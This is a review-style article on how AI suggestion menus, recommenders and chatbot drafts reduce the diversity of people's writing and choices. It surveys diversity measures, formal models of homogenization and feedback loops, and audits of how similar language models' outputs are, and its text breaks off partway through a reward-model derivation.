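# AI Suggestion Menus and the Diversity of Human Choices

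## What an AI menu is and how narrowing is measured

An AI suggestion menu is the set of options that an AI system shows a person who is about to write or choose something. Email programs suggest short replies, phone keyboards suggest the next word, online shops offer ranked lists of products, and chatbots offer lists of ideas or whole drafts. People can ignore these suggestions, but researchers suspect that picking from them makes what people write and choose less varied. They have looked for this effect in experiments, usage logs, and texts written before and after chatbots became widespread.

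*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google feature that put three short answers under an incoming email, any of which the recipient could use with one tap. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" the three were "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". The ten highest-scoring answers all meant yes, so a rule added by the engineers replaced the third suggestion with a refusal. The feature assisted with 10% of mobile replies in Google's Inbox app. Of the suggestions people used, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third. Because the system put its best guess first, these figures don't separate the effect of position from that of content.

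In January 2026 Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced a successor, Suggested Replies, which drafts a one-click response in the user's style that the user can edit. Fortune (2026), citing Google's internal data, reported that 70% of business users of Help Me Write, a related drafting tool, took its suggestion, but this figure does not measure how much they then changed it.

### How a menu narrows without forbidding anything

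A choice set contains every option a person could take, including those not on the menu. The person invited to the meeting, for example, could have sent any reply. The choice set for email is very large. In a sample of ten million short replies, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40% occurred only once. Few of these could reach the menu, because the engineers built the pool of suggestions from the most frequent sentences.

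A consideration set is the set of options a person thinks about before choosing. The idea comes from marketing research. Akchen and Mitrofanov (2023), in *Consider or Choose?*, illustrate it with a traveller who faces five hundred hotels, filters them by rating, price and number of stars, and compares only the three that remain. Real consideration sets are about that small. In a 1990 study that they cite, shoppers considered on average 3.9 brands of deodorant, 4.0 of coffee and 3.3 of frozen dinner. *Filtering Down to Size* (2023) defines the consideration set as part of the menu, which fits hotels and deodorants, but a person answering an email can also think of replies that are not on the menu. Models of choice usually include a default option that is always available, and here the default is to type one's own words.

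A menu narrows choices by limiting which options people consider. In a long-standing account of shopping that Akchen and Mitrofanov review, consumers search until the gain from finding something better is no longer worth the effort of looking. When the screen shows three acceptable replies, a sender gains less from composing a fourth and so stops early, and thousands of senders who see the same three replies end up choosing the same few. A menu can also widen choices, since a sender who would have typed "yes" out of habit may see a suggested refusal and choose it.

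A menu can offer fewer distinct choices than it has items. *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2019) gives the example of a system that suggests "Sure", "No problem!" and "Ok", which all mean the same thing.

Menus also differ in how easily a person can choose something they don't offer. An inline completion shows one option ahead of the cursor. The writer can reject it by continuing to type, but it appears mid-sentence, perhaps before the writer has decided what to say. A short list of replies or ideas encourages people to compare its items, though they can write their own in the empty text box beside it. Ranked feeds hold far more options, but most people look only at the top few. A shopper can search for something else but can't add a new product to the catalogue. A chat draft is a single option that contains hundreds of small decisions.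 The user can edit it or ask for another, but replacing its plot or argument means rewriting most of it.

For text, the natural measure of how closely someone kept to the menu is adoption, the share of the final text that came from AI suggestions. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) computes it by counting the runs of a fixed number of consecutive words in the final text that had already appeared in the chatbot's output, excluding any the user had typed first in the prompt. This count misses paraphrase, so a writer who keeps the chatbot's plot but rewords every sentence scores close to zero.

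Most suggested text now comes from language models, programs that assign a probability to every possible next word given the text so far. To write a reply, the program draws a word from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Temperature sampling draws each response independently, using a setting called the temperature to control how random the word choice is. At a low temperature the program nearly always picks the most likely word, and raising the temperature makes it pick rarer words more often. Because the draws are independent, ten requests can return ten versions of the same answer. Negatively correlated sampling generates the responses together, so that including one kind of response makes a similar one less likely.

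Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further on human preferences. People compare several responses to the same prompt (the candidate set), the developer stores their judgments in a preference dataset, and a reward model trained on that dataset scores how much people would like a response. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) argue that both stages pool people, because the model learns first from everybody's text combined and then from the combined labels of many annotators. They argue that separate sessions with a model therefore share a starting point, while different people each start from their own knowledge.

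### One writer's range and the range across writers

Choices can become less varied within one person or across many people. Individual diversity is how varied one person's choices or outputs are. Collective diversity is how much different people's choices or outputs differ from one another, and homogenization is a fall in collective diversity.

A researcher can measure either by sorting outputs into categories and computing the effective number of options, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Four themes with 25% each give 4. If one theme takes 70% and the other three take 10% each, the result is 1.9. The sum of squares is the chance that two outputs drawn at random fall into the same category, so a dominant category greatly lowers the effective number.

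In a hypothetical example, four poets write four poems each, and each poet keeps to one theme. They then all get the same assistant, which suggests the moon as a theme, and each poet writes half of their poems about the moon.

| | Without the menu | With the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 on the sea | 2 on the sea, 2 on the moon |
| Ben | 4 on war | 2 on war, 2 on the moon |
| Carla | 4 on trains | 2 on trains, 2 on the moon |
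| Dev | 4 on gardens | 2 on gardens, 2 on the moon |
| Effective number of themes per poet | 1 | 2 |
| Distinct themes among all 16 poems | 4 | 5 |
| Effective number of themes among all 16 poems | 4 | 3.2 |
| Chance that poems by two different poets share a theme | 0 | 1 in 4 |

Each poet now covers twice as many themes, and the pool has one more theme than before. But half of all the poems are now about the moon, and poems by different poets, which never used to share a theme, now do so a quarter of the time. Fleder and Hosanagar described the same pattern for recommender systems in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. These systems can push each person towards new products but push similar people towards the same ones.

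The figure for the whole pool mixes the two levels. Suppose the assistant had suggested four new themes and each poet had written one poem on each theme. The pool would still have an effective number of 4, even though all four poets had written on the same themes. Dividing the pool's figure by the figure per poet separates the levels. The result is 4 without the menu, 1.6 with the moon, and 1 with the four suggested themes.

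Deng and colleagues separate the levels in another way, by collecting ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time, from each person and each model session. Comparing only the first ideas shows how much people or sessions differ from each other at the start, and counting the new categories that each later idea adds shows how varied the ideas from one person or session are.

Studies of recommender systems sometimes apply the same pair of terms to the menu itself. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019) describes a system that recommends the same five distinct items to every user, so each list is varied but all the lists together cover only five items. Such figures measure what a system offered, and people may pick something else.

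Originality is how rare or unexpected a single output is compared with a reference pool, so it depends on the pool chosen. If none of the poems written before the assistant was introduced are about the moon, but eight of those written with it are, each of the eight looks original only when compared with the earlier poems. A study that scores assisted work against an older collection of human work can therefore report rising originality while collective diversity falls.

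### What the measures miss

The effective number of options is easy to interpret, but someone must first define the categories. It belongs to a family of formulas from ecology. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that these formulas assume that the share of each type is known and that all types are completely dissimilar. Under the second assumption, "Sure" and "Ok" count as two options, as different from each other as "Sure" and "Sorry". The Vendi Score avoids this problem by including the similarity between items in the count. Researchers can also choose categories by meaning. Deng and colleagues sorted each idea by industry context, psychological need and product form, with 28 categories in all, and measured the distance between two ideas as the number of those dimensions on which they differ. A language model assigned the labels, and a list of broader categories would have shown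 less variety in the same ideas.

Average pairwise embedding similarity needs no categories. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The measure is the mean similarity over all pairs. It is meant to compare meaning, but it is also affected by wording. In Deng and colleagues' study, two human ideas that both amounted to eating fruit every day had a similarity of only 0.37, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, worded in much the same way, scored 0.71. People vary their phrasing more than models do, so the measure exaggerates the diversity of their ideas. Embeddings and categories ranked the conditions in the same order, but the standardized gap between people and the model was two to three times as large with embeddings.

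The choice of embedding model can determine the result. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) used *emb-diversity*, a software tool with 22 embedding-based measures, none of them canonical, to compare about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance between essays was nearly the same for people (0.825) and models (0.824) with an embedding model for meaning, but much larger for people (0.348) than for models (0.089) with one for style. The near tie on meaning may be partly due to the design, because the pool spans several topics and many pairs compare essays on different subjects, which can hide convergence within a topic. Embeddings also miss deeper structure. In tests on solutions to mathematics problems, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that neither embeddings nor word overlap reliably captured differences in approach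 beyond coarse surface differences, and trying four embedding models did not help.

Word-level measures take less computation and are more transparent. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and n-gram diversity is the number of distinct n-grams in a collection divided by the total number, usually summed over runs of one to four words. The compression ratio is the collection's original size divided by its size after ordinary file compression, which stores repeated strings only once, so a higher ratio means more repetition. Neither measure accounts for meaning, so two paraphrases of one idea look varied. Adding a few nonsense words also raises the n-gram score, although *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) notes that people do not regard nonsense as diversity.

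Length distorts both. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports a compression ratio of 2.62 for a set of news articles but 2.37 for their first three sentences, because longer texts repeat more. On the raw figures, GPT-4's short summaries (2.36) look more varied than the full articles. When the researchers cut all the summaries to equal length, the models' summaries were less diverse than the human ones by compression ratio.

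Despite these faults, a difference between two groups is fairly safe evidence if it shows up in several kinds of measure, but a score for one person's text is not. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared scores from a language model acting as judge with embedding and n-gram measures across 60 experimental conditions. The judge and embedding scores for a condition's average novelty correlated at 0.91, and the n-gram scores correlated with each of the others at 0.72 or more. Agreement was weaker for individual outputs. The n-gram measures also came close to their ceiling at the second or third of the judge's five levels of diversity, so they can hardly distinguish fairly varied sets from very varied ones.

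Human ratings are expensive to collect at scale, and raters tend to confuse variety with quality. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) note that raters may interpret the terms creativity, originality and novelty differently, and that people may overrate or underrate their own work. A rater who reads only one story also can't know whether many other participants used the same plot.

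Showing that an AI menu narrows people's choices requires a comparison group working without the menu, because people converge even without AI. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) argues that diversity scores for models alone cannot show whether sharing a model adds crowding beyond what people would have produced anyway.

Pairwise scores are not independent of one another. A hundred stories by a hundred people form 4,950 pairs, and one very odd story lowers the similarity of 99 of them. A standard t-test assumes independent observations, so it makes the result look more certain than it is. Jo and Raghavan, who use several embedding and word-level measures in their trials, avoid this with a jackknife. They leave out one participant at a time, recompute the average, and estimate the uncertainty from how much the average changes.

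To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two group means by the standard deviation of the scores. This standardized effect size is called Cohen's d, or Hedges' g after a correction for small samples. In a meta-analysis of 28 studies, Holzner and colleagues found that people working with generative AI scored higher on creative performance than people working alone (g = 0.27), but their ideas were less diverse (g = −0.86).

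## Formal models of when a shared menu narrows choice

Suppose each person in a large group proposes one idea, and ten ideas are equally common. The effective number of options, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, is 10. An assistant then shows everyone the same three of those ideas. Half of the people pick from the menu, dividing evenly among its three items, and the other half propose what they would have proposed anyway. Each idea on the menu now gets 5% of the total from people who ignored the menu and 16.7% from people who used it, or 21.7% in all. Each of the other seven ideas keeps 5%. The squared shares now add up to 0.158, so the effective number of options falls to about 6.3.

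Now suppose the assistant draws three ideas at random for each person separately. Each person still sees only three, but all ten ideas appear equally often across people, so each keeps its 10% share and the effective number of ideas stays at 10. In this model, a short menu narrows the pool only if people share it.

The effect of a shared menu also depends on what people would have chosen without it. Suppose that without a menu, half of the people would choose the same idea and the rest would spread evenly over nine others, which gives an effective number of 3.6. If half of the people instead choose evenly from a menu of three of the rarer ideas, the common idea falls to 25%, each of the three rises to 19.4%, and the effective number rises to about 5.5. If the menu contains only the common idea and half of the people take it, that idea rises to 75% and the effective number falls to 1.8.

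| Ideas without a menu | No menu | Same three ideas for everyone | Random three for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equally common | 10 | 6.3 | 10 |
| One has half, nine share the rest | 3.6 | 5.5 (three rarer ideas) | 6.9 |

So the effect of a menu depends on whether people see the same one and on how varied they were without it. It also depends on how many people use it. If we draw two people at random, the chance that their ideas match is

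(1 − x)² × H + x² × M + 2x(1 − x) × C

where x is the share of people who pick from the menu, H is the chance that two unaided ideas match, M is the chance that two menu picks match, and C is the chance that an unaided idea matches a menu pick. With ten equally common ideas and a shared menu, H is 0.1, M is one third and C is 0.1, so at x = 0.5 the formula gives the same 0.158. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, derive a general version that uses degrees of similarity instead of exact matches.

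Because x is squared, light use of a shared menu has little effect. With ten equally common ideas, the effective number of ideas is still 9.8 when one person in ten picks from the menu, but it is 3 when everyone does. With one dominant idea, the effective number rises from 3.6 to about 5.6 when 44% of people use the menu, then falls back to 3.6 at 89% and to 3 when everyone uses it. The same menu can therefore widen a population's range of ideas while few people use it and narrow that range as use spreads.

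Nguyen and colleagues tested how well such curves predict diversity in settings they had left out of the fit. A curve based only on the share of people using the assistant had an average error of 0.031. The error fell to 0.016 when they added how varied the assistant's outputs were, how much those outputs differed from human ones, and how strongly the assistant influenced the finished text. They built their mixed populations by combining texts from separate groups, so no writer could react to another. The formula would fail if people who never use the assistant started imitating or avoiding the assisted work they read.

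### Recommenders that learn from past choices

A recommender builds its menu from what people chose earlier, so early choices affect later ones. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) model this with two products, white and black, and a fixed group of similar customers who each buy one product in turn. A customer without a recommendation buys white with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far, or either one with equal probability if sales are tied, and the customer accepts with probability r.

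When white leads, the next customer buys it with probability p(1 − r) + r. When it trails, the probability is p(1 − r). White's market share settles at one of those two values. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, it ends at 85% about 73% of the time and at 35% otherwise. The effective number of products is 1.7 without the recommender. With the recommender, it falls to 1.3 if white ends at 85% and rises to 1.8 if white ends at 35%. A stronger recommender makes the outcome depend more on luck. With p = 0.55 and r = 0.75, white ends up with either 89% or 14% of sales, depending on which product got ahead early.

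Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 customers and 50 products on a map of tastes. Customers initially know only some of the products. When the system recommends a product, the customer becomes aware of it for good and is more likely to choose it for that one purchase. Fleder and Hosanagar measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few take nearly all sales. It averaged 0.72 without recommendations and 0.81 when the system suggested what similar customers had bought most. A version that gave less weight to generally popular products still raised it to 0.74, even though each customer bought 1.83 different products on average instead of 1.67.

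This result depends on two assumptions. The recommender relies only on sales data, so it can't suggest a product that nobody has bought, and its suggestions persuade people as well as inform them. When Fleder and Hosanagar removed the persuasion, the Gini coefficient rose by only 1.4% under the standard system and fell by 1.4% under the one that gave popular products less weight. A list of the five best sellers produced a coefficient of 0.85, higher than either recommender, so both reduced concentration among shoppers who would otherwise have used such a list. The mechanism would be wrong if field tests found that shoppers who saw sales-based suggestions bought the leading products no more often than shoppers who saw none.

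*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studies what happens when a system trains on choices it has influenced. It simulates 100 users with fixed tastes and adds ten new items at every step. Each user takes one item per step and never repeats an item. Users have a good but imperfect idea of how much they would enjoy each item. They multiply this expected enjoyment by a weight for the item's position in the list and choose the item with the highest result. The weight falls so steeply that a user will choose the tenth item over the first only if they expect to enjoy it more than six times as much.

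To measure homogenization, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the system, and calculated what share of the items taken by either user had been taken by both. They compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender based on everyone's true tastes, because people with similar tastes should overlap somewhat. When a system trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal recommender's level and then returned to it. When it retrained at every step, the overlap kept growing under every method except random recommendation, with no matching gain in enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment generally overlapped the most with their nearest neighbour.

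This result depends on the system treating a choice as evidence of taste when the item's position partly caused it. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the training data to correct for this could both reduce overlap and increase enjoyment. A platform could test this explanation by training one copy of its system on all clicks and another only on clicks from randomly ordered lists. If similar users' choices overlapped equally under both, the feedback loop would not be the cause.

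Overlap and the Gini coefficient don't measure how varied one person's choices are. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) describes a simulation that measures this variety separately. Recommendations based on past consumption moved the whole population towards blockbusters and made users more alike, but barely changed the range of items each user consumed.

### Drafts that are close enough

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models how users decide how much effort to spend changing a chat draft. Each user's preference is a point on a line, such as the political slant of an article, and preferences across the population follow a bell curve. A user working alone produces exactly what they prefer, with a fixed amount of effort. The AI has information about the bell curve but not the user's place on it. The user's prompts and edits indicate roughly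 where they stand, and more effort makes this information more precise.

The AI returns a weighted average, w × message + (1 − w) × population average. The weight w is 0 for an uninformative message and would be 1 for a perfectly precise one. Writing the message takes effort equal to −(λ/2) ln(1 − w), where λ measures how hard it is to communicate, so perfect precision would take infinite effort. The user chooses the w that minimizes their total loss, which is this effort plus the expected squared distance between the text they get and the text they wanted. They work alone if that gives a lower loss than the best w.

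Take λ = 1 and measure preferences in standard deviations from the average. Users within 0.87 of the average, about 61% of the population, then send no information and accept the default, the text the AI writes for an average user. A user at 2 sends an informative message and gets a text at about 1.57 on average. Their total loss is 1.12, so they would do the work themselves if that meant a smaller loss. Users near 0.87, who find the default just good enough to keep, end up with the texts furthest from what they wanted.

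Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than preferences do, and that the loss of variety grows as communicating with the AI takes more effort. If people can also work alone, a tool that is very hard to communicate with may narrow outputs less than a moderately hard one, because the users with the most unusual preferences work alone instead.

In the model, a shared menu can narrow choice even when the AI is accurate and users are careful. The model assumes that people working alone express the full range of their preferences, so it can't show a menu widening choice when half of them would otherwise have had the same obvious idea. Its account of acceptance would be wrong if people kept the default equally often no matter how far it was from their own taste. Its account of homogenization would be in doubt if making personalization easier didn't make assisted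 texts more varied.

### When people's picks train the next model

Castro and colleagues also let each new AI train on the previous round's outputs. Suppose everyone must use the AI and no preference lies beyond some fixed distance from the average. As the range of preferences the AI has learned narrows, steering it away from the average takes more effort, until even users with the most unusual tastes accept the default. All outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. If preferences can lie any distance from the average, some users always find the effort worthwhile, so outputs never all become identical in a finite number of rounds, though variety may still shrink towards zero. If people can choose to work without the AI, variety stays above a fixed minimum.

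In their simulations, which texts enter the training data matters more than how many do. Preferences started with a variance of 1. Adding texts written by the most unusual 1% of people in each round kept the variance of outputs at 0.57, while adding texts written by the middle 50% left it at 0.05.

Retraining can also narrow a menu with several items. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures per request, users enlarge the one they like, and the enlarged pictures have gone into a public dataset. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this as a loop. Each candidate picture has a reward, a score for how much people like it. A user picks one of K candidates with probability proportional to e^reward, and the next model trains on the picks. With many candidates, each round multiplies the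 share of every kind of picture by its e^reward, then rescales the shares to sum to one. If there are two kinds, each starting at 50%, and one has twice the e^reward of the other, its share rises to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94% over four rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model repeatedly trained only on picks eventually produces only the highest-reward outputs. They also show that, with many candidates to pick from, t rounds of this training give the same result as the standard method of training a model to maximize a reward, with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the original model. Mixing real data into each round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the best fit to the original data.

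The collapse in these models depends on everyone sharing one taste. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models two tastes, each deciding a fixed share of the picks. If each taste gives little weight to the other's favourites, both groups of favourites survive in roughly those shares. Suppose 60% of picks follow taste A, and each taste gives the other's favourites at most a tenth of the weight it gives its own. If the share of A's favourites settles, it will lie between 56% and 67%. Outputs that neither taste rates near the top still disappear, so the two groups of favourites survive but the original range of outputs does not. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) also allows for differing tastes and treats a fixed set of reference data as a stabilizer.

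All of these loops hold people's tastes fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets users' preferences drift towards what the updated model produces. Differing tastes then protect variety only while they remain different. Evidence that minority tastes stay stable over several generations of a model would count against this drift and support the two-taste result.

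### Rewards for being different

Unlike the models so far, *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) penalizes people for making the same choice as someone else. Suppose two people use the same tool, which can produce an answer worth 3 or an answer worth 2, and they split the value if both give the same answer. Without competition, each would always give the answer worth 3. With competition, in equilibrium, each gives it four times out of five, which raises the effective number of answers from 1 to about 1.5. Total value would be highest if each gave it three times out of five, for an effective number of about 1.9. Raghavan proves more generally that more competitors or harsher penalties for duplicates make answers more varied, but never more varied than would maximize total value.

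He assumes that a user can make a tool's rarer answers more likely but can't change its ranking of answers from most to least likely. In his experiments with language models, rewording the prompt changed the ranking little, while switching to another model could change it a lot. If users could easily reorder answers through prompts, sharing a tool would constrain them much less. His model also applies only where giving the same answer as others is a disadvantage. It covers a novelist who may lose readers by using a familiar plot, but not someone who accepts a meeting in the same words as a colleague.

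### Why people take what a menu offers

The ten-idea example assumes that half of the people pick from the menu but doesn't explain why. Psychologists offer several explanations, which predict different amounts of narrowing.

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The users in Castro and colleagues' model weigh every tradeoff precisely, whereas a satisficer stops at the first acceptable item, so the order of the menu matters. If everyone who uses the shared menu finds its first item acceptable, three suggestions work like one, and the effective number of options falls from 10 to 3.1 instead of 6.3. If people satisfice, shuffling the menu should change what they pick. Satisficing would be a poor explanation if shuffling had no effect, or if logs and interviews showed that people compare all the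 items before choosing.

The default effect is people's tendency to keep an option that is already in place more often than they would choose it from a neutral list. Keeping it takes no effort, and people may read it as a recommendation. A complete draft in the text box is a default, while three unselected buttons are not. The default effect therefore predicts that the same sentence will end up in more messages as a prefilled draft than as a button, even when adding or removing it takes only one click.

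Fixation on examples can affect even people who reject the menu. In *Design Fixation*, Jansson and Smith (1991) gave designers a problem and showed only some of them an example solution. One task was to design a disposable spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or mouthpiece, but the example had both. Designers who had seen the example were more likely to include the forbidden features than those who had not.

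If AI suggestions work the same way, a count of accepted suggestions will understate their influence. In the ten-idea example, suppose one in five of the people who ignore the shared menu still proposes one of its ideas because they have just read it. The log still records half of the people as using the menu, but the effective number falls to 5.4. To test for fixation, a researcher can compare people who saw suggestions and rejected them with people who never saw any. If the two groups' texts are equally far from the suggestions, fixation is not occurring.

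People may also prefer the middle of the range they see. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) reports that making AI-generated designs more varied may not make people's final selections more varied. This weakens the case for giving each person a random menu. Suppose the ten ideas run from cautious to bold and everyone takes the middle item of their own random three. Nobody picks the most cautious or the boldest idea, and the effective number falls from 10 to 7.3, even though the menus together cover all ten ideas equally.

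## Audits of how varied AI-generated options are

Without recruiting users, researchers can estimate how often different people's menus match by sending many requests to language models and comparing the answers. Most of these audits compare ideas or wording, but one audit of 21 models compared the values that answers express. How often menus match depends on how much each model repeats itself and, when people use different models, on how much those models resemble each other.

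### Repeated requests to the same models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a motto for a social media page about success, and collected 50 answers to each from every model at a temperature of 1. The average embedding similarity between pairs of a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto.

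Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but that is a weak comparison because two answers to the same request share a topic, whoever writes them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8. The models therefore do repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest.

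Sorting answers by content shows the repetition more directly. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Of the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, for an effective number of about 1.4 comparisons. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this example overstates the repetition on other topics.

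People have also called time a river since antiquity, so we would need human answers to the same request to tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### People and models on the same task

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models, and based their main comparison on seven models from different developers. In the alternative uses test, participants list creative uses for an object such as a book or a fork. Wenger and Kenett embedded each list and measured the distance between lists as one minus their similarity. The average distance was 0.738 between people's lists and 0.459 between models' lists. Models' responses were also closer together when the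 task was to write a chain of associated words (0.534, against 0.835 for people) or name ten unrelated words (0.665, against 0.819).

On the alternative uses task, the models' individual lists were no less original than people's (0.711 against 0.696), so a user who sees one list cannot tell from it that other users are getting similar ones. The gap in distance halved when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, so phrasing explains part of it. Changing developer made little difference, since five versions of Meta's Llama were about as far from each other (0.441) as models from different companies (0.445).

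In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared 200 human ideas with 200 from GPT-4 for products that college students could buy for $50 or less. They drew the human ideas at random from a 2021 course with 50 business students. GPT-4's ideas were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.221 for the students' ideas. GPT-4's average was 0.428 when the prompt included six successful earlier ideas. When a language model rephrased all 400 ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap remained, so writing style explains little of it. GPT-4 also produced 35 of the 40 ideas that potential customers were most willing to buy, which gives each user a good reason to accept one of its ideas.

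Terwiesch and colleagues then reanalysed data from three earlier studies, one of which had two parts.

| Task and model | Similarity of human ideas | Similarity of AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Products for students, GPT-4 | 0.221 | 0.414 to 0.428 |
| Problems in reusing materials, GPT-4 | 0.254 | 0.448 to 0.642 |
| Solutions to those problems, GPT-4 | 0.382 | 0.559 to 0.678 |
| Consequences of an imagined event, GPT-4 | 0.112 | 0.270 |
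| Alternative uses, GPT-3 | 0.172 | 0.190 |

The AI ideas were more alike in every dataset, though the gap ranged from slight to very large. The ranges come from different prompts.

The way the researchers asked for ideas also had a large effect on how varied the ideas were. When GPT-4o, a later model, wrote ideas in batches of 100, the average distance between them was 0.679, compared with 0.773 for the students' ideas. When each idea came from a separate session, the distance fell to 0.452. In a batch, the model's earlier ideas are in its context, so it can generate different ones. Thousands of users who each ask for one idea are also using separate sessions, so an audit of long lists understates how similar their menus will be.

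Terwiesch and colleagues also mixed ideas from four companies' models. The mixed pool had an average distance of 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the students' result. This seems to conflict with Wenger and Kenett's finding that switching to another developer's model adds little variety. The long batches may explain the difference, because they push each model beyond the ideas it produces most often, which it shares with the other models.

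### Whether newer models are more alike

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They collected one answer from each model to each prompt and measured the distance between answers from models that different companies released around the same time. For prompts asking for alternative uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

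A newer audit, from November 2026, found that the trend depends on the measure. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.4-Nano, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They collected 30 answers per model to each of 279 requests and applied 25 measures. The average embedding distance was 0.101 between answers from the same model, 0.176 between answers from different models and 0.895 between random pairs of answers. They combined the three figures into one score:

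(0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91

A score of 1 would mean that two models' answers are as similar as two answers from one model, and a score of 0 would mean they are as different as random pairs. The score was only 0.34 when based on shared word sequences. Different models therefore tend to express similar content in different words.

Qiu and colleagues compared 15 models, one from each of five families in each year from 2024 to 2026. Over that period, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, as Patel and colleagues' results would suggest, but a measure that matches answers sentence by sentence rose by 9.6%. The sentence measure deserves more weight because it agreed better with human judgments of whether two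 answers meant the same thing (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.42 for embeddings).

The evidence that each model increasingly repeats itself is therefore stronger than the evidence that models are becoming more like one another. Qiu and colleagues chose small, cheap models because they needed so many answers, and the largest models may behave differently.

### Why models repeat themselves

One proposed cause is shared training data. In an article from Duke University, Wenger suspects that commercial models resemble each other because they all learned from the whole internet and have the same goal. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that developers use similar architectures and overlapping methods of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Shared data may explain why models resemble each other, but not why one model keeps giving the same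 answer, because a model's answers are much more varied before post-training.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss by having successive versions of one model, Tülu 3, continue poems. Diversity, again one minus the average similarity, was 45.4% before post-training. It fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It then fell to 10.8% after direct preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

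Other studies differ on which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. According to Qiu and colleagues, Karouzos and colleagues (2026) found that the stage depends on the training data and procedure. Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

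Preference training can also make different models' answers more similar. Qiu and colleagues compared Tülu 3 with another open model, OLMo 3, after each training stage. The embedding distance between their answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters share this tendency, the reward that a model learns to maximize is

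reward(y) = quality(y) + α log p(y)

where y is an answer, p(y) is its probability before post-training, and α is the strength of the bias. If β is the weight of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the best possible result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

p(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality(y)/β)

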